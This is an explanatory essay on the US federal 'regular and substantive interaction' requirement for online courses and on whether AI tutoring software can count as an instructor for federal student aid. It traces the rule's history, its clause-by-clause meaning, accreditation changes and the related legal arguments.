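# The federal "regular and substantive interaction" requirement and AI in online courses

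## What the interaction requirement is for

Regular and substantive interaction (RSI) separates online teaching from correspondence study under US federal student aid rules. An online course that supports such interaction between students and their instructor counts as distance education, and students can use federal grants and loans for it much as they would for a campus course. An online course without it counts as a correspondence course, the same legal category as lessons sent by post. Congress restricts aid for correspondence courses, and a college that relies on them too heavily loses federal aid altogether. The phrase entered the statute in 2008, when course software could store lessons, carry messages and mark quizzes but could not discuss a quiz with a student.

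Suppose a college offers a twelve-week online course in introductory accounting. An accountant on the faculty wrote the lessons two years ago, and her name is on the syllabus. A chatbot answers students' questions at any hour, another program marks the weekly exercises and comments on each mistake, and a third sends a reminder to anyone who has not logged in for five days. The accountant replies to students who write to her, but few do because the chatbot is faster. The students may well be satisfied. Is the course eligible for federal aid?

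The accounting course would probably count only as a correspondence course, unless the college changes what the accountant does. The U.S. Department of Education's *Distance Education and Innovation* (2020), the regulation in force since 1 July 2021, defines an instructor as someone who is responsible for delivering the course content and meets the qualifications set by the college's accreditor, a private agency whose approval the college needs to receive aid. The instructor has to offer contact on a predictable schedule and approach students who need help. In the accounting course, software does nearly all the answering, marking and prompting, while the accountant, the only person who qualifies as an instructor, waits for students to come to her.

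Maestro University, an online college based in Salt Lake City, advertises an education "powered by AI". According to its *About us* page, students learn at their own pace and the faculty serve as mentors and coaches as well as subject experts. New America's *The AI College* (2026), an investigation by a Washington think tank, is subtitled *How One For-Profit School Substituted Instructors with a Chatbot*, and its summary mentions potential legal violations and widespread frustration among students. The college and its critics disagree about how much of the teaching the faculty do, which is the point that matters for aid.

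### Who decides whether aid may pay

Federal grants and loans to students are called Title IV aid, after the part of the Higher Education Act of 1965 that covers them. Students apply to the federal government, but the money goes through the college, which deducts tuition and fees and gives them anything left over. The college must therefore qualify before its students can use the aid there, and it answers to several bodies, which one commenter on the 2020 rule called the "regulatory triad".

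A state authorizes the college to operate and handles consumer complaints from its residents. An accreditor reviews the quality of the college. The US Department of Education (the Department) recognizes the accreditors, certifies colleges for Title IV federal aid, writes the detailed rules and can demand aid money back. None of the three can admit a college to the Title IV program alone. The Distance Education Accrediting Commission (DEAC, 2026), which accredits colleges that teach at a distance, tells students that accreditation by a recognized agency is only one of the requirements for federal aid.

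Congress supplied the phrase "regular and substantive interaction," and the Department defines its terms and judges whether a college has met them. But the Department leaves some of the most important judgments to accreditors. WCET, a membership body for colleges that teach online, asked the Department to clarify the 2020 rule and received answers in 2022. According to WCET, the Department defers to accreditors on who is qualified to be an instructor, and accreditors may also approve further kinds of teaching activity as substantive. The Department decides other questions case by case, such as how active an instructor must be in a group discussion, for which it gave no general guidelines.

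So whether the accountant qualifies as an instructor depends on the standards of the college's accreditor. The Department judges whether she does enough, quite possibly years later in an audit.

The instructor qualifications that accreditors set may soon become less uniform. The Department released a new accreditation rule in October 2026, to take effect the following July. Spitalniak (2026) reports in *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul* that a new accreditor will no longer need two years of activity before it seeks recognition. It can instead meet other criteria, such as having standards and procedures in place and at least one application from a college or program. More accreditors would mean more sets of instructor qualifications, and a college with an unusual teaching model would have more agencies to choose from. It is unclear whether the new accreditors would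 be laxer.

Maestro University's case involves all three bodies. Maestro Education Group bought the institution, then called Bottega University, in December 2025, renamed it, and applied to DEAC for approval to take part in Title IV programs. The group also owns a fifth of a separate school, Maestro College. In June 2026 the college's accreditor, the Council on Occupational Education, ordered it to show why it should keep its accreditation. On 3 July the group withdrew the university's application for federal aid. On 14 July the council announced that it was revoking the college's accreditation, subject to appeal. In a letter dated 17 July, DEAC (2026) issued the university a similar order, with a copy to the consumer protection division of Utah's commerce department. Among other things, the university had to supply evidence for its claim that its adaptive tutoring "can outperform traditional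 universities". DEAC will review the response in January 2027.

The letter concerns ownership, finances and public claims, and contains no finding on whether students had enough contact with instructors. An AI-centered college can get into serious trouble with its accreditor before anyone has ruled on whether its teaching model provides enough of that contact.

### Mailed lessons and the limits of 1992

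The reason for suspicion of correspondence courses goes back to the first large federal student aid program, the GI Bill of 1944, which paid for the education of Second World War veterans. Around 637,000 of them used it for correspondence programs. *Regular and Substantive Interaction in Distance Education Programs*, an undated policy brief that argues against loosening the interaction requirement, reports that about 286,000 veterans enrolled in such programs in the first five and a half years and that 10.7 percent of them, some 30,600, graduated. It also cites a 1955 Census Bureau survey of 8,000 veterans of that war, in which half of those who had finished a correspondence program said that they had not used the training "at all" in their later jobs.

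These figures don't prove fraud, because a veteran could enroll to learn one skill and stop there, and the brief gives no completion rate for veterans who studied in classrooms at the same time. Still, more than eight veterans failed to finish for each one who did, at public expense, and the economics of correspondence schools could help explain why. A school that teaches by mail writes its lessons once, and each additional student costs it little more than postage and some marking, so its profit depends on enrollment. A student can also give up without anyone at the school noticing.

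The pattern returned in the 1970s, after low-income students became eligible for federal grants and loans. The Department's Inspector General, its independent audit office, repeatedly investigated correspondence schools and recommended more than once that Congress end their eligibility for student aid. A Senate investigation known as the Nunn Commission recommended the same. In 1992, Congress set limits instead, with the support of Education Secretary Lamar Alexander, who spoke of "many instances of student aid abuse involving correspondence courses".

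Under the main limits, which are still in force, a college cannot receive any Title IV aid if more than half of its courses are correspondence courses, or if half or more of its students take such courses. The penalty applies to the whole institution, so students who attend classes on campus also lose their grants and loans there. A college within these limits may still offer correspondence courses, but Congress also restricted how much aid students in those courses can receive.

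Much therefore depends on how the Department defines a correspondence course. In such a course, the college provides instructional materials and examinations, by mail or electronically, to students who are separated from the instructor. Interaction with the instructor is limited and is not regular and substantive, and the student initiates most of it. A course that consists only of a website with videos and automatic tests is a correspondence course, however good the videos are. Before the 2020 rule, the definition also said that such courses are "typically self-paced". Many online colleges, including Maestro University, describe their courses as self-paced and present this as a convenience to working adults.

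### How the phrase entered the law

The 1992 limits posed a problem for colleges that taught mainly through the new electronic media, because their students were also at a distance. In 1998 Congress created the Distance Education Demonstration Program, which let the Department waive some of the aid rules for a small group of institutions and observe the results. By 2005, 24 institutions were taking part. Enrollment at the eight that had participated throughout had grown by almost 700 percent, to more than 63,000, which implies that it began at roughly 8,000.

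Growth of that kind is good evidence that students wanted online programs but weak evidence that they learned much in them, since correspondence schools had also been good at enrolling people. The Department's final report to Congress in 2005 reflects both points. The Department favored full aid for online programs but urged Congress to keep them distinct from correspondence study. To do so, it proposed defining a "telecommunications course" as one that uses technology to deliver instructional materials to students separated from the instructor and to support "regular and substantive interaction" between students and instructor, whether live or with a delay.

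Congress opened aid to online programs soon afterwards, in the Higher Education Reconciliation Act of 2005. Interim regulations under the act required regular and substantive interaction in telecommunications courses from 8 September 2006, according to a federal audit of Saint Mary-of-the-Woods College in Indiana, cited by WCET (2016). The policy brief omits these regulations and goes straight to the 2008 reauthorization of the Higher Education Act, which wrote the requirement into statute and renamed telecommunications courses "distance education".

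The statute defines distance education as education that uses the internet or another listed technology to "deliver instruction" to students in a different place from their instructor. The technology must also support regular and substantive interaction between the two, which may be synchronous (live) or asynchronous (with a delay). The wording closely follows the Department's 2005 proposal, but Congress changed the delivery of instructional materials to the delivery of instruction. Because interaction may be asynchronous, a course needs no live sessions, and a written exchange spread over several days can satisfy the requirement.

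Congress did not define "regular", "substantive" or "instructor". For more than a decade, colleges inferred their meaning from the Department's letters and the Inspector General's audit reports, until the 2020 rule defined them.

### Teaching software and an older phrase

A course can fall short of the requirement without using AI. In November 2026 Sonya Christian, the chancellor of California's community colleges, began a review of whether the system's online instructors interact with students as state, federal and accreditation standards require. The review followed a report that some professors were teaching more than a dozen online classes at a time across several campuses, in some cases for well over $340,000. *Students could lose access to financial aid because of ‘low-quality’ online courses* (Echelman and Al Elew, 2026) describes the financial aid at risk if the colleges are found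 not to comply. Christian cautioned against assuming that faculty are doing something wrong just because they teach at more than one college. But an instructor's time is limited, and these classes raise the same worry that mailed lessons did, that the college has sold a course in which nobody has time for the student.

In 2008, interaction was a fair proxy for the time instructors spent on teaching. If a student got a considered reply to a question about the course, someone who knew the subject had almost certainly written it. Interaction was therefore evidence that the college had spent money on teaching, and a school that merely shipped materials could not easily produce it. Conversational software weakens that inference, because a college can now give every student prompt and relevant replies throughout a course at a small cost per student. The college's economics come to resemble those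 of a correspondence school, where the expense lies in building the course and each further enrollment is nearly all margin. Students may nonetheless receive something far better than a booklet, and the software can detect when a student stops participating and send a message.

How much of a problem this is depends on what one thinks the requirement is for. If the harm in correspondence study was that students sat alone with the materials, a capable tutoring program partly fixes it, and a rule that ignores such a program looks outdated. But the harm may also have been that colleges took public money without committing any qualified person to the students. In that case, the program fixes nothing and makes the omission harder to see. The history supports both views. The statute's wording fits the second better, because the interaction it describes is with "the instructor", and in 2008 hardly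 anyone would have taken that to mean a machine.

In the preamble to the 2020 rule, where it answered public comments, the U.S. Department of Education wrote that adaptive learning and AI tools had let colleges give personalized support on a large scale, possibly better than a traditional lecture course provides. It added that the tools might make interaction between faculty and students more regular and effective. The Department was optimistic about software that helps teachers reach their students, but it cited no study to support this view at that point.

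In everyday usage, "interaction" has since come to include exchanges with no instructor present. *Does AI deliver?* (Hudson, Rogers and Kunath, 2026), from Duke University's teaching center, describes AI tools that Coursera, a platform for large open online courses, began developing so that learners could have more engaging "interactions" in their courses. Federal aid rules still use the narrower sense, which requires an instructor. The University of Michigan advises its teachers that they may use automatic marking and generative AI feedback but must meet the interaction requirement by other means. On that reading, even if the accounting course logged thousands of prompt, relevant exchanges about debits and credits, only the few in which the accountant took part could count toward the requirement.

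## Reading the federal definition clause by clause

The Department defines distance education in section 600.2 of title 34 of the Code of Federal Regulations. FindLaw prints the full definition. The first two paragraphs largely repeat the statute, including its list of permitted media. Three more cover what Congress left open: who is an instructor, when interaction is substantive and when it is regular.

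Before the Department proposes a rule on Title IV aid, it must negotiate the wording with people from outside the government. For the 2020 rule, which contains these paragraphs, a subcommittee on distance learning prepared a draft and the full committee agreed on a revised version. The Department published that version, received comments from 238 parties and answered them in the preamble. Only the text of the rule binds colleges, but the answers to several practical questions appear only in the preamble.

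The negotiators disagreed about the definition's purpose. According to the report of the Distance Learning and Educational Innovation Subcommittee, the Department believed that Congress had wanted online students to receive about as much instructional support as students on campus. A few members replied that Congress had wanted to stop abusive correspondence schools. The Department had also first proposed letting accreditors define distance education and correspondence courses. The subcommittee generally opposed this, and the Department went back to defining them itself. The final text gives accreditors a say only over instructor qualifications and additional substantive activities.

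### One course at a time, through permitted media

A college has to meet the definition separately in each course, or in each competency where students advance by demonstrating skills. The U.S. Department of Education explained in the preamble that the limits on correspondence study are based on counts of courses, so an auditor has to be able to correct the classification of a single course. A college therefore cannot make up for too little interaction in an accounting course with extra interaction in a history seminar. Within a course, though, contact from different instructors adds up, so one may lead the discussions while another comments on essays.

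The media clause is the easiest to satisfy. A college may teach over the internet, by broadcast, cable, satellite or similar transmission, or by audio conference. It may use other media only in combination with one of these, so a course consisting of recordings on a mailed disc does not qualify. The earlier rule listed video cassettes, DVDs and CD-ROMs by name. Some commenters thought the replacement, "other media", was too vague, and the Department answered that the statute already prescribes the technologies and that the new wording just shortened the list. The technology must also both deliver instruction and support interaction, and many websites do only the first.

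### Who counts as an instructor

The third paragraph requires an instructor to be responsible for delivering the course content and to meet the accreditor's qualifications, and a person may meet only one of these conditions. A campus tutor with a doctorate in accounting may be qualified but have no responsibility for the course, while a teaching assistant may run the weekly discussion but lack the qualifications the accreditor requires. WCET's *What is “Regular and Substantive Interaction”?* advises colleges that are unsure about assistants or team teachers to ask their accreditor and document the reply.

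The Department first proposed a broader category, in which contact with any member of an "instructional team" could count. Subcommittee members liked the idea of teams but pointed out that the statute requires interaction with "the instructor", and several wanted the team to include a subject expert who would deal with students directly. The next draft called the instructor a "content expert" and left accreditors to define the term. The final text dropped that label and defined the role by teaching duties and qualifications set by accreditors.

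A college can still use a team, as long as the members whose contact it counts are qualified. Accreditors have considerable room to decide who is qualified. The U.S. Department of Education noted in the preamble that they can accept people who lack the usual faculty credentials, and that many already do where work experience matters more than an advanced degree. They can also accept someone only in a particular setting, for example a less experienced teacher only when working under an instructor of record who has overall responsibility for the course.

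Online programs often divide the work more finely than this. One commenter described specialists who mark assessments and give feedback but would not qualify as instructors, and argued that their feedback should count. The Department did not change the text. Feedback from an unqualified marker may help the student a great deal, but it does not help the course qualify as distance education. Which staff count as instructors was the central question in the Inspector General's 2017 audit of Western Governors University, a large online institution. Software cannot serve as an instructor either, according to the preamble.

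Two commenters disagreed over whether the rule should say "faculty" instead of "instructor". The Inspector General had objected to "faculty" in a 2017 bill, arguing that a college could then qualify through emails between students and professors about matters unrelated to the program. The Department thought this concern was exaggerated but kept "instructor" for a related reason, which was that the rule depends on what a person does, and some research faculty never teach. A professor's name on the syllabus is therefore not evidence that a course meets the requirement.

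To check qualifications, the Department reads the accreditor's written standards and its correspondence with the college. If these don't settle the matter, it asks the accreditor directly. When one commenter complained that standards differ among accreditors, the Department replied that the variation was appropriate and that the law bars it from regulating academic quality.

### What makes interaction substantive

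The fourth paragraph has a general condition and a count. Interaction must engage students in "teaching, learning, and assessment, consistent with the content under discussion". It must also include at least two of these five activities:

- direct instruction
- assessing a student's coursework or giving feedback on it
- giving information or answering questions about the content
- leading a group discussion about the content
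- any other instructional activity that the accreditor of the college or of the program has approved

The Department first proposed a much looser definition, under which interaction was substantive if it was "related to the course material under discussion". Several subcommittee members objected that colleges could then replace teaching with administrative check-ins. The final text excludes most of these check-ins. A reminder that an essay is due on Friday relates to the course but teaches nothing. Explaining to the student why the essay's second argument fails is feedback on coursework.

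Commenters asked whether a college had to provide both of its chosen activities throughout the term, or even in the same session. The U.S. Department of Education replied that the college must perform at least two of the activities over the period in which the student completes the course. It did not set an order or frequency, and it declined to require direct instruction. WCET takes the safer reading, cautioning that one discussion thread and one graded assessment would still not be enough, because substantive interaction must also be regular. Nobody has said in general terms how many threads would be enough.

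The rule does not define "direct instruction", and some colleges and accreditors had taken it to include recorded lectures. In a letter that WCET received in October 2022, the Department limited the term to "live, synchronous instruction", in which the instructor and student are online and communicating at the same time. A recorded lecture therefore can't count as one of the two activities the rule requires, though it can still be good teaching, and aid can still pay for a course that presents all its content through recordings.

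One could dispute this interpretation because "direct" does not always mean "live" in Section 600.2. Its definition of the clock hour, a unit of study common in vocational programs, covers an "asynchronous class" with an opportunity for "direct interaction" between instructor and students. The letter also lacks the force of a regulation, since it is an answer to an association's questions. But a college would gain little by disputing the interpretation, because an instructor who comments on assignments and answers questions about the content already performs two of the listed activities without any live session.

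The fifth activity lets accreditors extend the list. The Department suggested in the preamble that an accreditor might approve co-curricular activities, which complement the coursework. It had earlier floated a waiver for teaching models that satisfied the statute but not the regulation. The Department called this an "escape valve" because it doubted that it could revise its rules quickly enough to keep up with new models. Some subcommittee members thought the idea was important. Others thought it gave the Department too much power and could not see how the statute permitted it. The compromise draft left the waiver out, so a college with an unusual model has to fit it into the ordinary definition.

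### What makes interaction regular

The fifth paragraph sets two duties that a college must carry out before the student completes the course. The first is to provide opportunities for substantive interaction on a "predictable and scheduled basis", in proportion to the length and content of the course. The second is to monitor the student's academic engagement and success, and to make an instructor responsible for "promptly and proactively" engaging with the student when the monitoring shows a need or the student asks.

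The draft said "predictable and regular" where the final rule says "predictable and scheduled." Commenters pointed out that it was circular to define regular interaction as regular, and the Department changed the word. It wanted students to have occasions they could prepare for. Several college and association web pages still print the draft's phrase, and a course reviewer who relies on one of them may pass courses that fall short. For example, an instructor who answers every email within a day arguably interacts regularly but hasn't scheduled any interaction.

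"Opportunity" was the other contested word. One commenter wanted it deleted so that every student would receive substantive interaction, and feared that the line between distance education and correspondence study would otherwise blur. The U.S. Department of Education refused because a college cannot guarantee that students turn up, and noted that most colleges need not take attendance in campus courses either. An instructor who is available at a set time in an online chat or video meeting can satisfy the scheduling requirement even if no student comes. In its 2022 letter, the Department confirmed that scheduled office hours can count.

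Contact that students start does not make interaction regular. The accountant in the earlier example may have written forty careful replies to students' emails, and those replies are substantive, since she is answering questions about the content. The rule even requires her to respond promptly when a student asks for help. But if the course relies on students to begin every exchange, the Department treats it as a correspondence course, because in the legal definition of such a course the student initiates most of the interaction. Holding a chat session at a fixed hour helps with regularity even if no student attends, but the instructor must also actually perform two of the listed activities.

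The definition sets no minimum frequency for interaction. The Department had proposed to define "regular" as "once per week". Some subcommittee members expected this to produce check-ins that students neither needed nor wanted, while another warned that too long an interval could harm quality and put taxpayers' money at risk. The Department dropped the fixed interval and later wrote that a college might decide to offer an opportunity for interaction every two weeks or every month in a self-paced course. It also told the subcommittee that self-pacing itself had little to do with the distinction between distance education and correspondence study, which is why it removed the phrase "typically self-paced" from the definition of a correspondence course.

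The college must provide the opportunity for interaction *before* the student finishes, which can be a problem in self-paced courses. Suppose the accountant holds one live session on the last day of each month, and a quick student begins on the 2nd and completes the course on the 20th. That student never had a scheduled opportunity, so on a literal reading the college has not ensured regular interaction for them. A schedule that fits the typical student may need an earlier or additional session for the fastest.

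Colleges asked the Department what "promptly and proactively" means and how to judge whether opportunities for interaction are in proportion to the course. According to WCET, the Department answered that it would decide both case by case. It added only that a college must be able to document the length of the course in weeks of instruction and its credit hours or the equivalent. An eight-week course for three credits presumably needs more frequent contact than a sixteen-week course for the same credits, but the rule contains no formula.

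The monitoring duty depends on the separate definition of academic engagement. Submitting an assignment, taking an exam, joining an assigned online discussion and working through an interactive tutorial all count as engagement, but only logging in does not. Software that only records logins therefore tracks the wrong thing, as the automatic reminder in the accounting course did. The college may use software for monitoring, and the Department accepted in the preamble that sophisticated tracking systems would qualify. It also said that no college needs to buy one, since instructors have always noticed trouble by reading assignments and marking quizzes. The college can't delegate the response to software, because an instructor must contact the student.

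### Why the rule requires both a schedule and monitoring

The subcommittee had joined the two duties with "or", so a college could have complied either by scheduling interaction or by monitoring students and having an instructor step in when needed. The subcommittee had self-paced programs in mind. The U.S. Department of Education recounts in the preamble that compulsory scheduled contact had led to perfunctory phone calls and class sessions that did students little good. With "or", a self-paced program could have skipped scheduled interaction and had its instructors spend their time on the students who, according to the data, were struggling.

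The full committee changed the word to "and", and many commenters asked the Department to change it back. Advocates of competency-based programs feared that the scheduling requirement might push those programs into a fixed timetable. Others objected to the monitoring requirement, saying that many colleges lacked the technology, that tracking tools would raise costs and invade privacy, and that nobody expected as much of courses on campus. One commenter argued that the Department should allow more flexibility because the Inspector General would audit against whatever it wrote.

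The Department kept "and", arguing that the schedule requirement was lighter than it looked, since colleges set the frequency and students need not attend, and that teachers had monitored students since before the internet existed. These answers are fair but limited. Each duty also makes up for a weakness in the other. A college with only a schedule could hold office hours every week while a third of the class silently gave up. If it only had to monitor, it could set its alerts to fire so seldom that instructors might speak to almost no one. The subcommittee's worry about perfunctory contact remains, because the optional session that replaced the pointless compulsory phone call wastes less of the student's time but can be just as perfunctory.

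### What the Department checks

In the preamble, the U.S. Department of Education named five factors that it considers when it judges whether a college's online teaching qualifies:

1. The college delivers the instruction through permitted media.
2. The instructors who interact with students meet the accreditor's requirements for teaching the subject.
3. Instructors engage in at least two forms of substantive interaction in the course or competency.
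4. The college has set up scheduled and predictable opportunities for interaction, and expects instructors to monitor each student and to act on what they find.
5. Instructors respond when students ask for instructional support.

The fourth factor differs slightly from the regulation. The rule requires the college to monitor students and the instructor to step in, but in its list of factors the Department expects instructors to monitor students as well. A college that buys a tracking system and shows the results only to its advising office may satisfy the text of the rule and still face questions from a reviewer. Sending the same results to the instructor avoids this problem.

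The Department looks for two internal controls: academic policies that tell instructors what to do, and a system for monitoring or periodically evaluating the college's online programs to see whether instructors keep following those policies. It does not expect a record of every exchange, or of the minutes that instructors spend on each kind of interaction.

The accounting course could meet the definition while keeping all of its software, including the chatbot that answers questions at midnight. The accountant could hold a live session every second Tuesday, write her own comments on two of the weekly exercises, and check the results each Friday, writing to students who have stopped submitting work or are failing. If the accreditor's standards qualify her to teach accounting, she would then be providing direct instruction and feedback on a schedule, with monitoring and outreach. This would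 take several hours of her time each week, and more as enrollment grows, because she would have more students to comment on and contact.

### Where the definition stands in December 2026

The current wording of the definition took effect in July 2021, but two newer sets of rules affect how it works in practice. In January 2025 the Department decided that colleges must report which of their aid recipients take distance education or correspondence courses. The requirement begins on 1 July 2027, a year later than the Department first proposed, according to *Ed Department Changes Reporting Requirements for Online Colleges* (2025), a news item from NAICU, the association of private nonprofit colleges. Commenters on the 2020 rule had asked for this kind of data. The reports won't show whether a college has classified its courses correctly, but they will put its classification on record, including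 any claim that none of its online students take correspondence courses.

NAICU's *Final Regulations Issued on Host of Education Issues* reports that the 2025 package left out accreditation, although it had been part of the negotiations. The Department took up accreditation again a year later. WCET's *Accreditation Reform Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the new negotiating committee reached consensus with no dissenting vote, and that the Department planned to finish by 1 November. The Department released the final rule on 29 October 2026 and published it in the Federal Register the next day. The rule takes effect on 1 July 2027.

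The accreditation rule does not change the definition of distance education, which is in section 600.2 of the regulations. The proposal published in August, the Department of Education's *Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization* (2026), would amend only one section of part 600, section 600.11, on colleges that change accreditors or use more than one. Spitalniak reports that the Department made "no substantive changes" between the proposal and the final rule. The rule also leaves accreditors their powers over instructor qualifications and extra substantive activities.

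The conditions under which accreditors use those powers will change. The Department of Education proposed requiring accreditors to apply their standards in ways that reduce administrative burden and support lower-cost educational models, and it wanted colleges to move toward "cost-effective practices for staffing". An accreditor that insists on many highly qualified instructors in each online course might find that harder to defend. But the proposal would also require accreditors to ensure that colleges comply with all applicable federal laws, including the interaction requirement. I don't expect either provision to settle how strict accreditors are about instructors.

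Colleges will also find it easier to change accreditors, which might tempt some to look for a lenient one. When the Department loosened the accreditation rules in 2019, it expected that colleges with weaker results might do this, but it found in its 2026 proposal that fairly few colleges had changed accreditors.

The choice of accreditor affects disputes as well as teaching. Under the 2020 rule, when a college appeals an audit finding that it misclassified a course as distance education, the U.S. Department of Education relies on the requirements of the college's accreditor or state agency to evaluate the appeal. A college therefore has much more to support its case if its accreditor has clear written standards on who may teach.

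Some of those standards may soon change, because the new federal accreditation rule requires accreditors to revisit their standards. Public attention has gone mostly to other parts of the rule, and *Trump Finalizes Accreditation Overhaul, Raising Concerns of Politicized Oversight* (Blake, 2026) leads with its new standards on intellectual diversity and civil rights law. *Columbia’s accreditor to review standards after Department of Education finalizes accreditation rule* (Cherukuri, 2026) reports that the Middle States Commission on Higher Education announced its review on 6 November. An instructor who meets an accreditor's qualifications in the spring of 2027 may need to be reassessed in the autumn, even though the federal definition will not have changed.

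## Deciding whether an AI system can be the instructor

Under the current rule, an AI system cannot be the instructor of an online course, however well it teaches. The Department said so in the 2020 preamble, two years before the release of ChatGPT, in reply to commenters on opposite sides of the question.

One commenter wanted the Department to confirm that students need not interact "exclusively with a human instructor". Another was concerned that the draft described substantive interaction as "engaging students" in teaching, learning and assessment without specifying who had to engage them. A college could also choose activities that involved neither a live lesson nor a group discussion, so it might have been able to comply by using software that marked work and answered questions. To rule this out, the commenter proposed the words "engagement between students and instructors".

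The Department made no changes for either of them. It told the first that learning with AI or other adaptive software counts as academic engagement, "with or without the presence of a human instructor". It told the second that only people who qualify as instructors can meet the interaction requirement. A college may still offer "substantive interactions with machines", but these do not help a course qualify as distance education. The Department considered the extra wording unnecessary because the definition already requires interaction between students and instructors.

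The U.S. Department of Education based this answer on who takes part in the interaction, not on the quality of the exchange, so better AI does not change the result. The Department was thinking about future tools when it kept AI out of the instructor's role, since the same preamble extends academic engagement to technologies "in their infancy or not yet invented". It did so even though an "AI tool" in 2020 usually meant courseware that picked the next exercise, not a program able to discuss a student's essay. By January 2024 chatbots were in wide use, and WCET still read the passage to mean that AI may augment an instructor but not replace one. It advised colleges to address AI directly in their policies on interaction.

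### What contact with AI does count toward

Academic engagement, which colleges must monitor, is a wider category than interaction with an instructor. The Department said the two are "not synonymous" in its reply to a commenter who thought they were the same and urged it to drop its definition of regular and substantive interaction. Academic engagement also matters elsewhere in the aid rules. When a student disappears mid-term, for example, the college has to work out when the student withdrew, because it may have to return part of the aid. An hour's work with an AI tutor is evidence that the student was still taking part.

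Time spent learning with AI can count toward aid in programs that measure progress in clock hours. Many vocational programs measure progress this way because the licensing rules for their occupations also count hours. A clock hour is a 60-minute period in which the student spends at least 50 minutes in instruction or active participation. The Department first proposed that an online clock hour must be a live class. Numerous commenters objected that this would shut out working students, and the final rule also counts activities that students do in their own time, if they interact with technology that can monitor and document how long they take part. The preamble gives learning with AI as an example.

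The college must be able to document what kind of engagement took place, and its technology and procedures must be good enough to record the time each student spent. It can't estimate the hours from the amount of work a student hands in. The U.S. Department of Education worried that online clock hours would otherwise turn into unsupervised homework.

A barbering student who spends 50 monitored minutes with an AI tutor on sanitation rules can earn a clock hour even though no instructor took part. But an online course made up entirely of such hours would be a correspondence course. The preamble requires some, but not all, of the clock hours in a distance education program to involve substantive interaction with instructors, and it does not give a proportion. A college that gets this wrong risks subjecting its students to the limits on correspondence study. They would then count as half-time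 at most when the college calculates their Pell Grants, the main federal grants for low-income students.

In July 2024 the Department proposed to stop counting asynchronous clock hours for aid, but it left that change out of the distance education rule it published in January 2025, so the 2020 provision allowing those hours stands.

The same hour with a tutor counts as a clock hour but not as regular and substantive interaction because the two rules measure different things. A clock hour records how much a student did, which software can log about as well as a person can. The interaction requirement concerns what the college provided, and there the Department wants a qualified person to be involved.

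### The words "individual" and "instructor"

Only the text of the rule binds colleges, so a college defending an AI instructor would start there. The rule defines an instructor as an "individual", and American courts have considered in patent law whether an AI system can be an individual. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied for patents on inventions he attributed to an AI system called DABUS. The Patent Act defines an inventor as an individual, and in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) the appeals court that hears patent cases held that this means a human being. It relied on *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), in which the Supreme Court said that "individual" ordinarily means a natural person unless Congress indicates otherwise.

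*Thaler* does not control the meaning of an education regulation, but its reasoning carries over easily. Nothing in the definition of distance education suggests a wider meaning, and the preamble also refers to instructors as people. The Department explained that it preferred "instructor" to "faculty" because it looks at "a staff member's instructional function, rather than that person's faculty role". That sentence is about the function of a staff member, and it served to exclude professors who don't teach, so it gives little support to an argument that whatever performs the function should qualify.

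A court would probably not need the preamble to reach this result, because the word "individual" is not very ambiguous. Since *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), courts defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation only if the text remains genuinely ambiguous after they have tried to interpret it themselves. The preamble is still useful as evidence of what the Department meant, and it leaves colleges no excuse for misunderstanding the rule.

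The Department could replace the word "individual", but not quickly. It would have to repeat the negotiation and public comment that produced the 2020 rule. Under the Higher Education Act, rules on Title IV aid must also be final by 1 November to take effect the following July. The deadline for July 2027 has passed, so an amendment would ordinarily take effect in July 2028 at the earliest, although the Secretary may let colleges adopt a new rule sooner.

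A new definition would still have to fit the statute, which requires interaction between students and "the instructor". The 2020 preamble presents the exclusion of AI as a consequence of that wording, so a later Department would have to explain why its predecessor was wrong. For forty years, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, unless Congress has left the question to the agency. A Department that favored AI instructors could therefore lose in court even with a carefully argued rule.

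The structure of the statutory definition weighs against reading "instructor" to include software. The statute lists technologies that "deliver instruction to students who are separated from the instructor" and that support interaction between the two, which makes the technology the channel between student and instructor. If software were the instructor, it would be both at once, and it would be hard to say what the student was separated from. There is a respectable argument for the broader reading. Congress did not write "human instructor", and nouns of this kind can come to refer to machines, as "computer", once a job title, did. Courts also apply general words in old statutes to things that nobody had thought of when Congress passed them. But the same argument would cover a website with videos and automatic quizzes, which also instructs people and is the standard example of a correspondence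 course.

The statute is therefore a more durable obstacle than the rule, and much more durable than the preamble, though Congress could remove it with a one-sentence amendment.

### Whether an accreditor could let AI in

Under the definition, accreditors set instructor qualifications and can approve "other instructional activities". Either power might seem to offer a way around the Department's answer.

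Suppose an accreditor decided that an AI tutoring program that passes the accounting exams and answers students more accurately than most lecturers is qualified to teach accounting. The program would then meet the qualification requirement in the definition of an instructor, but the definition also requires an instructor to be an individual, and the accreditor cannot change that requirement. The preamble likewise describes the accreditors' discretion as a power to "designate individuals as instructors".

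A college might treat an AI system as a junior member of a team that works under an instructor of record. Commenters disagreed about teams in general. One called distance education a team effort in which the line between instructors and other staff is arbitrary. Another feared that "quasi-professionals" would end up teaching advanced subjects and would only tangentially monitor student discussions. The U.S. Department of Education did not object to teams, but it counts only students' contact with the qualified members. An AI system may do a large share of a team's work, as a course designer or a technician may, but the college cannot count that work as interaction.

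An accreditor's power to set instructor qualifications could still matter a great deal to an AI-centered college, because it affects whom the college can employ as instructors. An accreditor might accept a lightly qualified person, and the federal definition doesn't limit how many students one instructor may have. A single employee could then be the instructor for a thousand students while software did most of the teaching. That employee would still have to provide scheduled contact and prompt outreach, and probably couldn't do so for a thousand students. But a college might well try it if its accreditor did not object.

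Accreditors will soon face less scrutiny from outside academics when they make such choices. The EDU Ledger's *ED Moves to Loosen Accreditor Rules* (2026) reported in August that the Department's accreditation proposal would make peer review optional, and the proposal has since become final without substantive changes. In peer review, people from other colleges evaluate an institution, and they are among those likely to ask who is actually teaching.

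The second power lets an accreditor approve other kinds of activity, but not change who must take part in them. An accreditor could sensibly add to the list a conference in which an instructor and a student go through the transcript of the student's sessions with an AI tutor. The conference would count because an instructor takes part. If the accreditor approved the tutoring sessions themselves, they would still be interaction with a machine. The commenter who wanted the phrase "between students and instructors" was worried about this, and the Department replied that the rest of the definition already covers it.

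Disputes are still most likely over this second route. A commenter asked whether accreditors would have to publish a list of approved activities or could decide case by case under vague standards, which might let nearly every college pass. The Department listed the factors it would examine but did not settle the point. A college whose accreditor had approved "AI-guided tutorials" in writing could cite that approval on appeal, where the Department relies on the accreditor's requirements. The college should still lose, because an accreditor's approval does not turn a tutorial into contact with an individual, but it could plausibly claim to have acted in good faith.

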